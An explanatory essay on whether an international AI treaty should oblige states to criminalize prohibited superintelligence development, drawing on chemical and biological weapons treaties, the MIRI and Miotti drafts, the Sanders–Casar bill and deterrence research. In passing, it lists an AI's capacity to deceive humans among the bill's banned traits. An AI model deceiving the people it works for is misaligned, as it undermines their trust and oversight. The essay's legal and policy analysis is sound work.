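# Should an AI treaty require states to make prohibited AI development a crime for individuals?

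## What would a duty to criminalize require, and of whom?

Some researchers propose a treaty in which states would agree to limit or halt work toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at all or most cognitive tasks. No such treaty is in force. Treaties bind states, but companies and their staff do most of the training and research that this one would restrict. A *criminalization duty* is a clause that requires each member state to make specified conduct by individuals a crime in its own law. Treaties in other fields contain such clauses, which vary widely in strength, and the negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide how strong to make theirs or leave it out.

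Suppose a treaty bans any training run above a compute threshold, a limit on the computation used to train a model, and requires declarations of chips, facilities and training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. An executive at an AI company orders a run at three times the treaty's threshold. To hide it, a researcher on her staff files a declaration that gives a tenth of the true figure.

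If the treaty binds only states, a state that promised not to permit such runs is responsible when one takes place on its territory. Other members can protest, demand an explanation, and perhaps impose sanctions. The treaty places no duty on the executive or the researcher, so they have committed a crime only if their country's own law criminalizes what they did. It may well do so, since governments can pass criminal laws that no treaty requires, and lying to a regulator is probably already an offence in many places. If no such law existed at the time, parliament can pass one afterwards, but it will apply only to later acts. Under the principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, an act must have been punishable when the person committed it.

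If the treaty includes a duty to criminalize and the state has honoured it, both of them face charges at home, she for ordering the run and he for the declaration. The state still answers to the other members for the run, so individual liability adds to the state's liability rather than replacing it. The duty also lets other states complain earlier. A government that has not passed the required law by the deadline is in breach on that day, even if nobody has trained anything.

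A criminal court would have to consider the mental element, meaning what an accused person must have known, intended or disregarded to be guilty. This would be easy to prove against an executive who knew the size of the training run when she ordered it. It would be harder to prove against one who signed a budget without asking how much computation the run would use, and a researcher who copied a wrong number from a colleague's spreadsheet may not be guilty of any crime.

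### From the treaty to the courtroom

The treaty obliges the state to pass a law, which the state's own prosecutors and courts then apply to people. Laws passed to carry out a treaty are called implementing legislation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1990s ban administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), works this way. It "is not self-executing", according to the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), and each state must give its obligations effect in domestic law.

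In practice, much of the work is rewording a ban on states as a ban on persons. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists what states may never do. The model law that the organisation's preparatory staff circulated in 1996 copied that list almost word for word after the phrase "No person shall". The drafters added two verbs that Article I lacks, "own" and "possess", so that the law would work against terrorists. They also advised penalties severe enough to deter, and noted that some countries' drafts already went up to life imprisonment. An AI treaty could be adapted in the same way, with "no state shall permit a training run above the threshold" becoming "no person shall conduct one". Someone would then have to decide whether the ban covers the investor, the cloud provider and the engineer who kept the cluster running.

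None of this would make the executive an international criminal. International law applies directly to individuals for a few crimes, such as genocide and war crimes, and an international court may try them. For example, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which states adopted in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, lists the use of poison gas in war as a war crime. Someone who only manufactures the gas in a private laboratory is tried in a national court under a national statute. The OPCW also mentioned a bolder proposal from the Harvard–Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological arms control, for a convention that would make developing or possessing such weapons an international crime that any country's courts could try.

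National courts handle most prosecutions, even for the gravest offences. International courts have neither the resources nor the powers to prosecute every perpetrator (Zgonec-Rožej and Foakes, *International Criminals*, 2013). A duty to criminalize prohibited AI development would rely on national courts from the start.

### Five strengths of clause

Treaty drafters can word a duty to criminalize in several ways. The table gives examples from treaties on arms control and hijacking. These are only analogies, so they don't show that any of the wordings would work for AI.

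| Clause | What the state must do | Example | What happens to the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Keep its own promise | Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Depends wholly on national law |
| "Prohibit and prevent" | Stop the conduct by means of its choice | Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention | Anything from a withdrawn permit to prison |
| Unspecified penalties | Attach some penalty to the conduct | Export-control paragraph of Security Council Resolution 1540 | Possibly only a fine |
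| Named crimes | Make listed acts criminal in domestic law | Article VII(1)(a) of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Trial at home |
| Named crimes with reach abroad | Also cover acts abroad, and try or hand over suspects it finds | 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking | Trial at home or in the member state where she turns up |

The largest step is probably from unspecified penalties to named crimes. If a treaty leaves the penalties unspecified, a state can comply with administrative ones, such as fines or loss of a licence, which need no criminal conviction. The company would normally pay the fine, and a rich company may treat it as a cost of the training run.

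Named crimes also help states cooperate. Before a government extradites someone or shares evidence, it often has to check that the act is an offence in both countries, a condition called double criminality. If one member punishes an oversized training run with prison and its neighbour has only a licensing rule, the neighbour may be unable to extradite an executive charged over the run. The OPCW warned of this problem for chemical weapons, and added that a wide gap between two countries' penalties could also obstruct legal assistance.

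If she does board a plane, two further provisions become relevant. Extraterritorial jurisdiction lets a state prosecute acts committed outside its territory, for example by its own nationals. An extradite-or-prosecute duty obliges a state that finds a suspect on its territory to try her or hand her to a state that will. *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014), by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, traces the treaty versions of this duty. A 1929 convention against counterfeiting currency required states to make the offence punishable at home, but it left jurisdiction over acts abroad optional and required prosecution only once a state had refused extradition. The 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking is stricter. A state that finds the suspect and does not extradite must submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception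 whatsoever", wherever the offence took place. Later conventions on hostage-taking, torture, bribery and the physical protection of nuclear material followed the Hague wording, often with changes.

The *Final report* (2014) of the International Law Commission's working group divides these clauses into two types. Under the first, a state must prosecute only after it has refused an extradition request. Under the second, the duty to prosecute or extradite arises once the suspect is present in the state's territory. The choice could determine whether an AI executive is prosecuted. If her own government approved the run, it has good reason not to request her extradition. Under the first type, the country where she now lives would then have no duty to prosecute her unless it refused a request from another state with jurisdiction. The report also lists a "third alternative", surrender to a competent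 international tribunal, which can satisfy the duty, but no such tribunal exists for AI offences.

Even the strict version requires the state only to put the case before its prosecutors, not to secure a conviction. The Commission recalled that the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius had written of extraditing or *punishing*, and that modern lawyers replaced "punishing" because the suspect may turn out to be innocent.

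### Three weapons instruments compared

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Its Article IV obliges each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of the banned weapons on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The article doesn't define which measures are necessary, so one government may impose prison sentences while another relies on permits and inspections, and both can claim to have complied. The members' review conferences have since urged states to cover breaches of every provision of the convention, but the article's text hasn't changed. The draft AI treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also uses the verbs "prohibit" and "prevent"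 in its opening article.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Article VII(1), in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, "including enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity". India's national authority for the convention, the NACWC, reads this as most people would, as a duty to criminalize the prohibitions in national penal law (*Information About the Convention*). But the OPCW wrote in 1998 that penal legislation "may involve either criminal or administrative sanctions". On that reading, the best-known criminalization duty in arms control leaves some room for fines. This is hard to reconcile with the same note's mention of life imprisonment for the worst violations, and perhaps the OPCW had minor breaches in mind. Either way, negotiators who want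 prison to be available for AI offences would do well to write "criminal offence" rather than "penal".

Article VII also requires each party to extend its penal law to natural persons of its nationality, wherever they act. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, an engineer who ran prohibited training from a rented data centre overseas would fall within his home state's law, but that state would not have to extend its law to his company's foreign subsidiary. The article requires states to cooperate and provide "the appropriate form of legal assistance", but not to extradite or prosecute suspects. Some states went beyond the text, including Sweden, which gave its courts jurisdiction over crimes against the convention regardless of who commits them or where.

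The third model, *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), is a UN Security Council resolution rather than a treaty. It binds all states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so no government could opt out. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private actors who make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and those laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. These are terms from criminal law, and the drafters very likely expected states to make the conduct a crime. But although the Council was concerned about nuclear terrorism, this paragraph of the resolution does not specify a type of penalty or explicitly require prison. Only a later paragraph, on export controls, mentions "criminal or civil penalties", and it lets states choose between them.

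The resolution defines non-state actors as those "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a scientist who builds a weapon on government orders may fall outside the laws it requires. An AI treaty that copied this definition could likewise exempt developers working under government orders. Article VII of the chemical convention has no such exception and refers to natural and legal persons in general. None of the three texts specifies a mental element for the offences, so each legislature decides whether careless violations are crimes.

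### Three kinds of conduct

An AI treaty might turn acts that differ in kind into crimes. Prohibited development covers both the AI training and the AI research that the treaty bans, which are quite different activities. Evading declarations is a different kind of wrong from either.

Training is the most tangible of the prohibited activities. A run needs large amounts of chips, electricity and money, it leaves records, and a few people at the top of a company usually decide on it. The legal limit is a numerical threshold on the run's size. Arguments about criminal liability mostly concern the mental element, meaning whether the accused knew the run would cross the threshold or deliberately avoided finding out. Scher and colleagues propose that unauthorized development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating ASI. That presumption is sensible between governments, since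 nobody can prove what another state secretly wants. In a criminal statute, it would relieve the prosecutor of having to prove the executive's purpose, and a court that presumes innocence might well reject it. A legislature could avoid this problem by making knowledge of the run's size enough for guilt.

Evading declarations looks more like everyday crime. Legislators can punish someone for lying on an official form, as they do for false tax and customs papers, without deciding whether ASI is dangerous. Where a company reports to its government and the government reports to the treaty body, a researcher's false figure makes the state's declaration false without any official knowing it. The OPCW recorded that some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention made false declarations an offence in their own right, along with refusing access to inspectors, disabling monitoring instruments and damaging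 seals. Some of these parties used only administrative penalties for lesser breaches.

Restricted research, which a treaty would monitor or ban because it advances AI capabilities or undermines verification, is by far the hardest of the three to turn into a crime. The act may consist of working out an idea, such as a training method that needs a tenth of the computation, which no meter would detect and which people sometimes discover by accident. Publishing and teaching might count as well. If a technical body can move the boundary as the science changes, lawful work could become criminal within a month, though the rule against retroactive punishment that protected the executive from a late statute would also protect a researcher whose work predates the change. A treaty could require states to create specific crimes for oversized runs and false declarations, but leave them free to choose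 the penalty for restricted research.

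## What do current AI treaty drafts and bills say about punishing individuals?

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement with the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt ASI development. Their penalty clause covers restricted research, the hardest conduct to criminalize. An executive who orders an oversized training run falls instead under a more general duty in Article I, which requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" ASI development within its jurisdiction. As in the Biological Weapons Convention, this wording lets each government choose how to do so.

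The penalty clause, Article IX, paragraph 1(b), requires each state to give a domestic agency the job of penalizing researchers and organizations for restricted research, and to pass or amend whatever laws the agency needs. Like the export-control paragraph of Resolution 1540, the clause doesn't specify the penalties, but it does require them to be proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter.

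The MIRI draft does not require criminal penalties. If anything, its wording suggests non-criminal ones, since agencies normally impose fines and withdraw licences, while courts send people to prison. The two conditions don't settle whether penalties must be criminal either. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and then provides for fines. A government could sign the MIRI draft, set large fines for AI companies and claim to have complied. Another member might respond that no fine deters a company that expects ASI to make it the richest in the world, and the dispute could last for years.

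The clause is also drafted too broadly. Article VIII divides restricted research into prohibited research and controlled research, which may go ahead under monitoring. Article IX calls for penalties to deter all restricted research. Read literally, it would have states punish scientists for controlled research that Article VIII allows. Scher and colleagues presumably meant to penalize only prohibited research and controlled research that someone hides from the monitors, and a legislature would have to write the offence that way.

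### What the MIRI commentary adds

In their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues go further than the clause itself. They write that penalties "may need to be severe" and cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and imprisonment for unauthorized disclosures. In a footnote, they raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. They evidently have prison in mind for the worst cases, but they put it in the commentary, which would not be binding.

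They concede that the 1946 precedent may not apply directly, and the doubt is reasonable because the penalties they cite are for passing on secrets. Under an AI treaty, a researcher could face punishment for working out a better training method, even if she told no one. The Act came closer to this with the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone, including a scientist in a private company, produced it. Whether that doctrine is constitutional remains unresolved. The Supreme Court might have ruled on it after the US government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

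Scher and colleagues also suggest that the US could use existing laws to restrict AI research. Export-control law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, so a researcher may need a licence to explain her work to a foreign colleague. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid patent applicants to disclose, publish or use their inventions. The government could therefore punish some AI researchers without creating a new crime. But these laws mainly control the spread of knowledge and would do little to stop a company from training an oversized model in its own data centre.

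Much of what the draft would do to individuals is monitoring and financial support rather than punishment. US and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics. Monitors could track where those people now work, and auditors from both countries could be stationed inside high-risk organizations. The number of people to monitor may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. They also suggest that funding could support AI researchers whom the treaty puts out of work, much as the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs in the 1990s.

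The draft is weaker on suspects who cross borders. Article VIII forbids states from assisting prohibited research, for example by funding, hosting or supervising it. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. They want each government to be responsible for stopping the part on its own territory. However, neither Article VIII nor Article IX requires states to extradite or prosecute suspects, or to punish their nationals for research abroad. If the employee moved to a fourth member state after investigators found the project, neither article would require that state to try him or hand him over.

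A state that never passed its penalty law would violate the agreement. Under Article XI, the Executive Council could then act against the state by requiring more monitoring, making it give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending that other members take protective action.

### The 2023 compute-cap draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier proposal, would require less of states. Each state would undertake "to prohibit" the development, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty. The draft has no penalty clause. Its obligations are close in strength to "prohibit and prevent", although the main prohibition doesn't include "prevent".

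Miotti's draft lets each state decide whether to prosecute individuals. It requires states to protect whistleblowers, investigate credible threats, and tell the UN Security Council when they suspect an individual or group of developing a highly dangerous AI system. Miotti took some principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the convention's requirement that states pass penal legislation. The draft allows states to add stricter rules, which could include prison sentences.

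Neither draft includes a duty to criminalize, so someone who wants one would have to add it. The omission from the MIRI draft is probably deliberate, since Scher and colleagues clearly considered severe punishment in their commentary. Perhaps they wanted a text that countries with very different legal systems could sign.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, is much more explicit about prison. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, described the bill as "forthcoming", and the two unveiled it on 23 September.

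In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face a "corporate death penalty". They must dissolve, lose their charter and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), so they couldn't budget for the penalty as they might for a fine. The penalties also cover attempts to violate or circumvent the bans, so prosecutors could act before anyone had finished building ASI.

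The bill's maximum penalty of twenty years would apply only "in some cases", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying ASI, whose definition the sponsors changed slightly between the two September dates. It would also pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

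The executive in the earlier example ordered a run at three times the MIRI threshold. At 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the run was less than a third of the bill's limit, so the pause would not cover it. If the United States joined the MIRI agreement and relied on this pause to carry out the training ban, some runs prohibited by the agreement would remain legal under US law. The researcher who understated the run's size might also escape punishment under this bill, because he would not have been hiding a violation of the pause.

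She could still violate a broader ban in the same bill, on systems with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the bill lists six such characteristics. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

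Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system of this kind, even inside their own company. The ban on funding covers investors, whom a treaty's ban on training might not reach. Congress or the courts would have to decide whether a cloud provider "possesses" a customer's model stored on its servers.

The bill is harshest in the state of mind it requires for guilt. Reason reports that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means that a person knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. An executive who signed a training budget after her engineers warned that the model might show a banned trait could be guilty, even if she hoped it wouldn't. An executive who didn't know of the risk would probably not be. A researcher who copied a colleague's wrong number in good faith would have a strong defence, but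 a weaker one if he had noticed that the number looked far too low.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already develop. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which described current AI models as able to automate research and hack into computers. Courts would apply the statute rather than the press release, and they might read "automate" narrowly. But an employee deciding whether to keep working on a current model couldn't be confident of that, and might go to prison if courts read the word broadly.

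Some of those employees support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times reported that a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed it. They aren't a representative sample of AI company staff, but they show that not everyone in the industry sees such a law as a personal threat.

The same report said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate, but it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win Republican support. According to Reason, when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred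 back to the broader bill, so it is unclear whether the smaller one would keep the prison terms.

There is no treaty for the bill to implement, but it would make it US policy to seek international agreements against ASI, and the new department would work on them with the State Department. The sponsors' summary refers to preventing ASI "anywhere in the world" but does not mention asking other countries to imprison their own developers. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A treaty requiring states to criminalize prohibited AI development would partly address that objection, since foreign executives would face charges in their own countries for the same conduct.

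Before the Sanders–Casar bill, Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to cut AI ties with China had also proposed prison terms. It borrowed its penalties for illegal imports and exports from US export-control law, under which a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Sanders–Casar bill has the same maximum sentence but sets a lower bar for what the defendant must have known.

### Existing AI laws

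Existing AI laws rely mostly on fines. Under the EU AI Act, a company that engages in a banned practice, such as social scoring, can face an administrative fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models who breach the separate duties that apply to them face a lower maximum of €15 million or 3%. For a very large company, 7% of turnover can be billions of euros, but the company pays the fine, and the executive who made the decision may face no penalty beyond a lost bonus.

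California's 2025 frontier-AI law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. New York's RAISE Act also relies on civil penalties. Both laws mainly cover safety plans and incident reports, and neither bans training above a threshold, so their use of civil penalties is not good evidence that the drafters considered and rejected prison for prohibited development.

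The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which states negotiated and opened for signature in 2024, mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must adopt "legislative, administrative or other measures" to carry it out, which leaves the choice of penalty to the state. The treaty doesn't name any crimes, though it also doesn't ban any training runs.

The United States has even less at federal level. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 created a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. Because the process is voluntary, a company commits no offence by ignoring it.

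### Where governments stand

The US government is the largest obstacle to a treaty with any penalty clause. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI development as a race that the United States is winning against China. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying in the same speech, "We will only encourage superintelligence".

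That line is less informative than it sounds because Trump was probably talking about AI in general, not systems that surpass humans at most tasks. He had decided that government documents should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. His rejection of international control is much harder to discount.

Sanders gave the speech in the week of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and he wanted the two presidents to agree on restrictions that would rule out ASI. Other American politicians also want a deal with China, but not necessarily one with criminal penalties. Roll Call reported that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". A treaty could require inspections of companies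 and governments without creating crimes for individuals.

Even a US president who favoured a duty to criminalize would need Congress's support. Two-thirds of the Senate would normally have to consent to the treaty, and both chambers would have to pass the criminal law unless existing statutes already covered the conduct. American negotiators might therefore prefer a clause like MIRI's, which would let Congress impose only fines.

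## Would the threat of prison deter executives and researchers?

Requiring prison terms makes sense only if the threat of prison would change what some executives and researchers do. If fines deterred AI developers just as well, a treaty clause that let Congress choose fines would be almost as effective.

In the usual model of deterrence, a person commits a crime if the gain is larger than the punishment multiplied by her chance of receiving it. Suppose one country threatens executives with 20 years in prison for ordering a training run larger than the treaty allows, but convicts only 5% of those who do so. The expected sentence is 0.05 × 20, or one year. A neighbouring country threatens five years and convicts half of them, so the expected sentence there is 2.5 years. The neighbour has the stronger deterrent, although its maximum sentence is shorter.

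Either threat can fail to deter someone who wants to build ASI badly enough. If an executive would accept ten years in prison in exchange for building ASI, and thinks her project has a 40% chance of success, her expected gain is worth four years in prison to her, and neither country's law would stop her.

### Certainty and severity

In this model, a government that detects few violations can compensate with longer sentences. Durlauf and Nagin study this trade-off by varying the probability of punishment and the length of the sentence while holding their product constant. A 5% chance of 20 years and a 20% chance of five years both equal one expected year in prison, so they would equally deter someone who cared only about the product.

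A 20% chance of five years in prison would probably deter most people more than a 5% chance of 20 years, even though the expected sentence is one year in both cases, because a year in prison two decades from now seems less bad than one that starts next month. If an executive counts each year as 10% less bad than the one before, 20 years seem about as bad to her as 8.8 years would without that discount, and five years about as bad as 4.1. Multiplied by their probabilities, the long sentence counts as 0.44 years and the short one as 0.82, so the likelier punishment deters her almost twice as much.

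Research on ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in his chapter *Deterrence*, finds far more evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. One explanation he discusses is that an offender also faces informal penalties, such as other people's disapproval, which may matter as much to her as the length of the sentence. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes an earlier Nagin review, calls the chance of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2024) likewise ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, since a person facing prison may rationally want to get it over with.

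People also have to know about a risk before it can deter them. According to *Criminal penalties for collusion*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, Kleck and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 US counties and found no association between actual punishment levels and what respondents thought they were. That result may not apply well to AI companies, whose technical staff are a small group and whose lawyers would tell them about a new prison term within days. The staff might still misjudge their chance of being caught, particularly if nobody had yet gone to trial.

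The treaty's deterrent effect would therefore depend heavily on how well its inspectors could detect violations. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a high-end AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and frontier training takes thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large projects with many researchers and chips. But they concede that a few researchers with commonly available hardware could pursue other approaches to AI, and that verifying research controls would be complex. The chance of punishment might be around 50% for an oversized run in a known data centre and around 5% for restricted research on a private computer, though nobody has measured either.

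Those chances would also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a violator could match today's result with about one twenty-seventh of the computation, so inspectors would have to find a much smaller cluster. The ban on algorithmic research is supposed to prevent this, but such research is the hardest prohibited conduct to detect.

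Even convicted offenders may not go to prison. *Why Price Fixers Should Go to Prison* reports that US courts sentenced 126 people in criminal price-fixing cases in fiscal years 1984 and 1985. The government recommended jail for 107 of them, but judges jailed only 40, about 32% of those sentenced. If judges treated AI executives the same way, the neighbouring country's 50% conviction rate would give a 16% chance of prison and an expected sentence of 0.8 years. That is less than the one year expected under the harsher law if every conviction there led to prison. These figures are four decades old and American sentencing has changed since, but U4 reports a similar pattern in Ireland, where courts convicted 18 individuals in four cartel cases and gave most of them fines and suspended sentences.

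### What the reviews of company crime found

No country has imprisoned anyone for prohibited AI development, so the nearest evidence comes from other offences that people commit on behalf of companies, though the analogy is quite weak.

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched for all quantitative studies of legal measures against corporate offending and included 265 in their review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. Some used official records, while others asked people whether they would break the law in an imagined situation. Nearly half of the results used to calculate effects concerned environmental offences, and about 30% concerned financial ones.

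Simpson and colleagues found that punitive sanctions had little measurable effect on individuals. In eleven results from cross-sectional studies, which compare people or firms at one point in time, the average correlation between sanctions and compliance was 0.029, where zero means no relationship and one a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.14, so sanctions could slightly deter crime or slightly increase it. The average for companies was 0.083, also statistically insignificant. Across all types of measure, 16 of 25 average effects pointed towards deterrence, but only four were significant, and Simpson and colleagues called their findings inconclusive.

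The review doesn't establish whether prison deters executives, because it groups prosecutions, fines and other penalties together as punitive sanctions. It also had too few studies to estimate how a new law affects individuals, which is what treaty negotiators would most like to know. Studies that lacked statistical controls or relied on people's own reports found larger deterrent effects, so better research might have lowered the estimates further.

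Combined measures did better, with an average correlation of 0.096 for individuals and 0.114 for companies in studies where authorities used several kinds of intervention together. Both effects were statistically significant but small, and they came from only five results for individuals and six for companies. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works*, later analysed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and again found that only combinations consistently deterred both individuals and companies. They also thought that consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element might have a substantial effect on companies. This research offers little support for an AI treaty with prison terms but few inspectors, and somewhat more for one with regular inspections, licensing and prosecution for the worst cases.

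### Prison for price-fixers and fraudsters

Price-fixing resembles a prohibited training run because a few people with authority plan it in secret for their company's benefit, and they have time to think about the consequences. The US Justice Department has long argued that "stiff prison sentences" are the best deterrent (Whelan 2014). It learned from interviews and research that some executives who fixed prices in other countries deliberately kept their cartels out of the United States to reduce their risk of prison (U4), which may be its best evidence. In data up to 2003, no individual accused of cartel activity in the US had asked for prison instead of a fine.

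Both findings suggest that executives fear prison, but the department has a stake in the answer because it brings the prosecutions. A statistical test would be better but is hard to run. Harrington (2022) points out in *Developing More Vigorous Anti Cartel Enforcement by Promoting Deterrence* that authorities can observe convicted cartels but not deterred ones. A fall in convictions might mean that fewer executives are colluding, or that more of them are getting away with it.

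Another problem with applying the American cartel example to AI is that deterring a crime in one country can leave it continuing in others. Executives who avoided the United States went on fixing prices elsewhere. American customers still benefited, because a cartel that doesn't operate in America does less harm there. But if the treaty's supporters are right about ASI, an oversized training run that moves from California to another country is just as dangerous to Californians.

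The best-designed study of prison for white-collar offenders is *Punishing Financial Crimes* (Huttunen, Kaila and colleagues, 2026), which used the random assignment of cases to judges in Finland. Some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants can receive different sentences by luck, and later differences between them can be attributed to prison. Huttunen and colleagues found that a prison sentence reduced reoffending by 42.9 percentage points over three years, and also reduced the likelihood that the defendant's colleagues would commit crimes by 27 percentage points.

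For AI, the effect on colleagues matters more than the effect on the offender. A state can't rely on reforming someone after she has built ASI, so the law has to deter people who haven't yet offended. The Finnish colleagues may have been reacting to the imprisonment of somebody they knew, which is a more vivid warning than a law that has never been enforced. A treaty might need a few prosecutions, perhaps for false declarations, before AI staff took the threat as seriously as those colleagues did.

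There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect outside Finland. Finnish prisons emphasize rehabilitation, and the study's estimates are for defendants whose sentence depended on which judge they were assigned. Only 11% of financial-crime defendants in Finland go to prison, according to the American Economic Association's *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (2026). Unlike the Finnish study, an older American study by Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, which U4 describes, found that prison made no difference to offenders' likelihood of rearrest. It followed 742 convicted offenders for 126 months.

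### Why fines might not reach the people who decide

A company can absorb a fine, sometimes insure against one, or pass the cost to its shareholders. It can also quietly reimburse an employee who is fined. If she is sentenced to prison instead, a loyal employer could soften the punishment by paying for her lawyers, supporting her family and promising her a job on release, but she would still have to serve the sentence herself.

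Raising corporate fines might not solve this. In *Antitrust Sanctions*, Ginsburg and Wright argue that ever-higher corporate fines are a misguided answer to weak deterrence in cartel cases. Klimczak et al. use evidence from the US financial market to argue that monetary penalties fail to deter in certain cases. Part of the difficulty is that a fine can't take more than the company has, and a start-up that has spent all its investors' money on chips has little left. U4 notes that cartel fines large enough to match the harm might be more than the company could survive. The same would be true of almost any fine proportionate to the dangers that Scher and colleagues attribute to ASI.

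Fines can also punish the wrong people, because shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine even when the manager who broke the law owns no part of the company. Some AI company founders hold large stakes and would feel a big fine, but a salaried head of research might barely notice it. Both would have reason to fear prison, though a founder who expects to control ASI might still take the risk.

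### Would a few refusals stop a project?

Supporters of criminal penalties can argue that the law wouldn't need to deter everyone. If frontier AI depends on a few hundred people, as Scher and colleagues suggest, a project might collapse if some of them refused to work on it.

The numbers behind this argument are rough. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors listed for six prominent models or model families, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They then allowed for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that don't publish enough detail. For the much smaller critical group, they cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people he would trust with an enormous computing budget at "sub-150". That is one executive's opinion, and it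 doesn't show that a project would fail without those people.

The effect of refusals depends on how easily the project can replace people. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company has 20 critical researchers and needs any five of them to finish. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the company will almost certainly keep enough. If each has a 75% chance of refusing, the company still has about a 59% chance of keeping five. At 90%, that falls to about 4%. Deterrence would therefore be unlikely to stop the project unless nearly everyone refused, or one or two of the refusers had skills that nobody else could supply.

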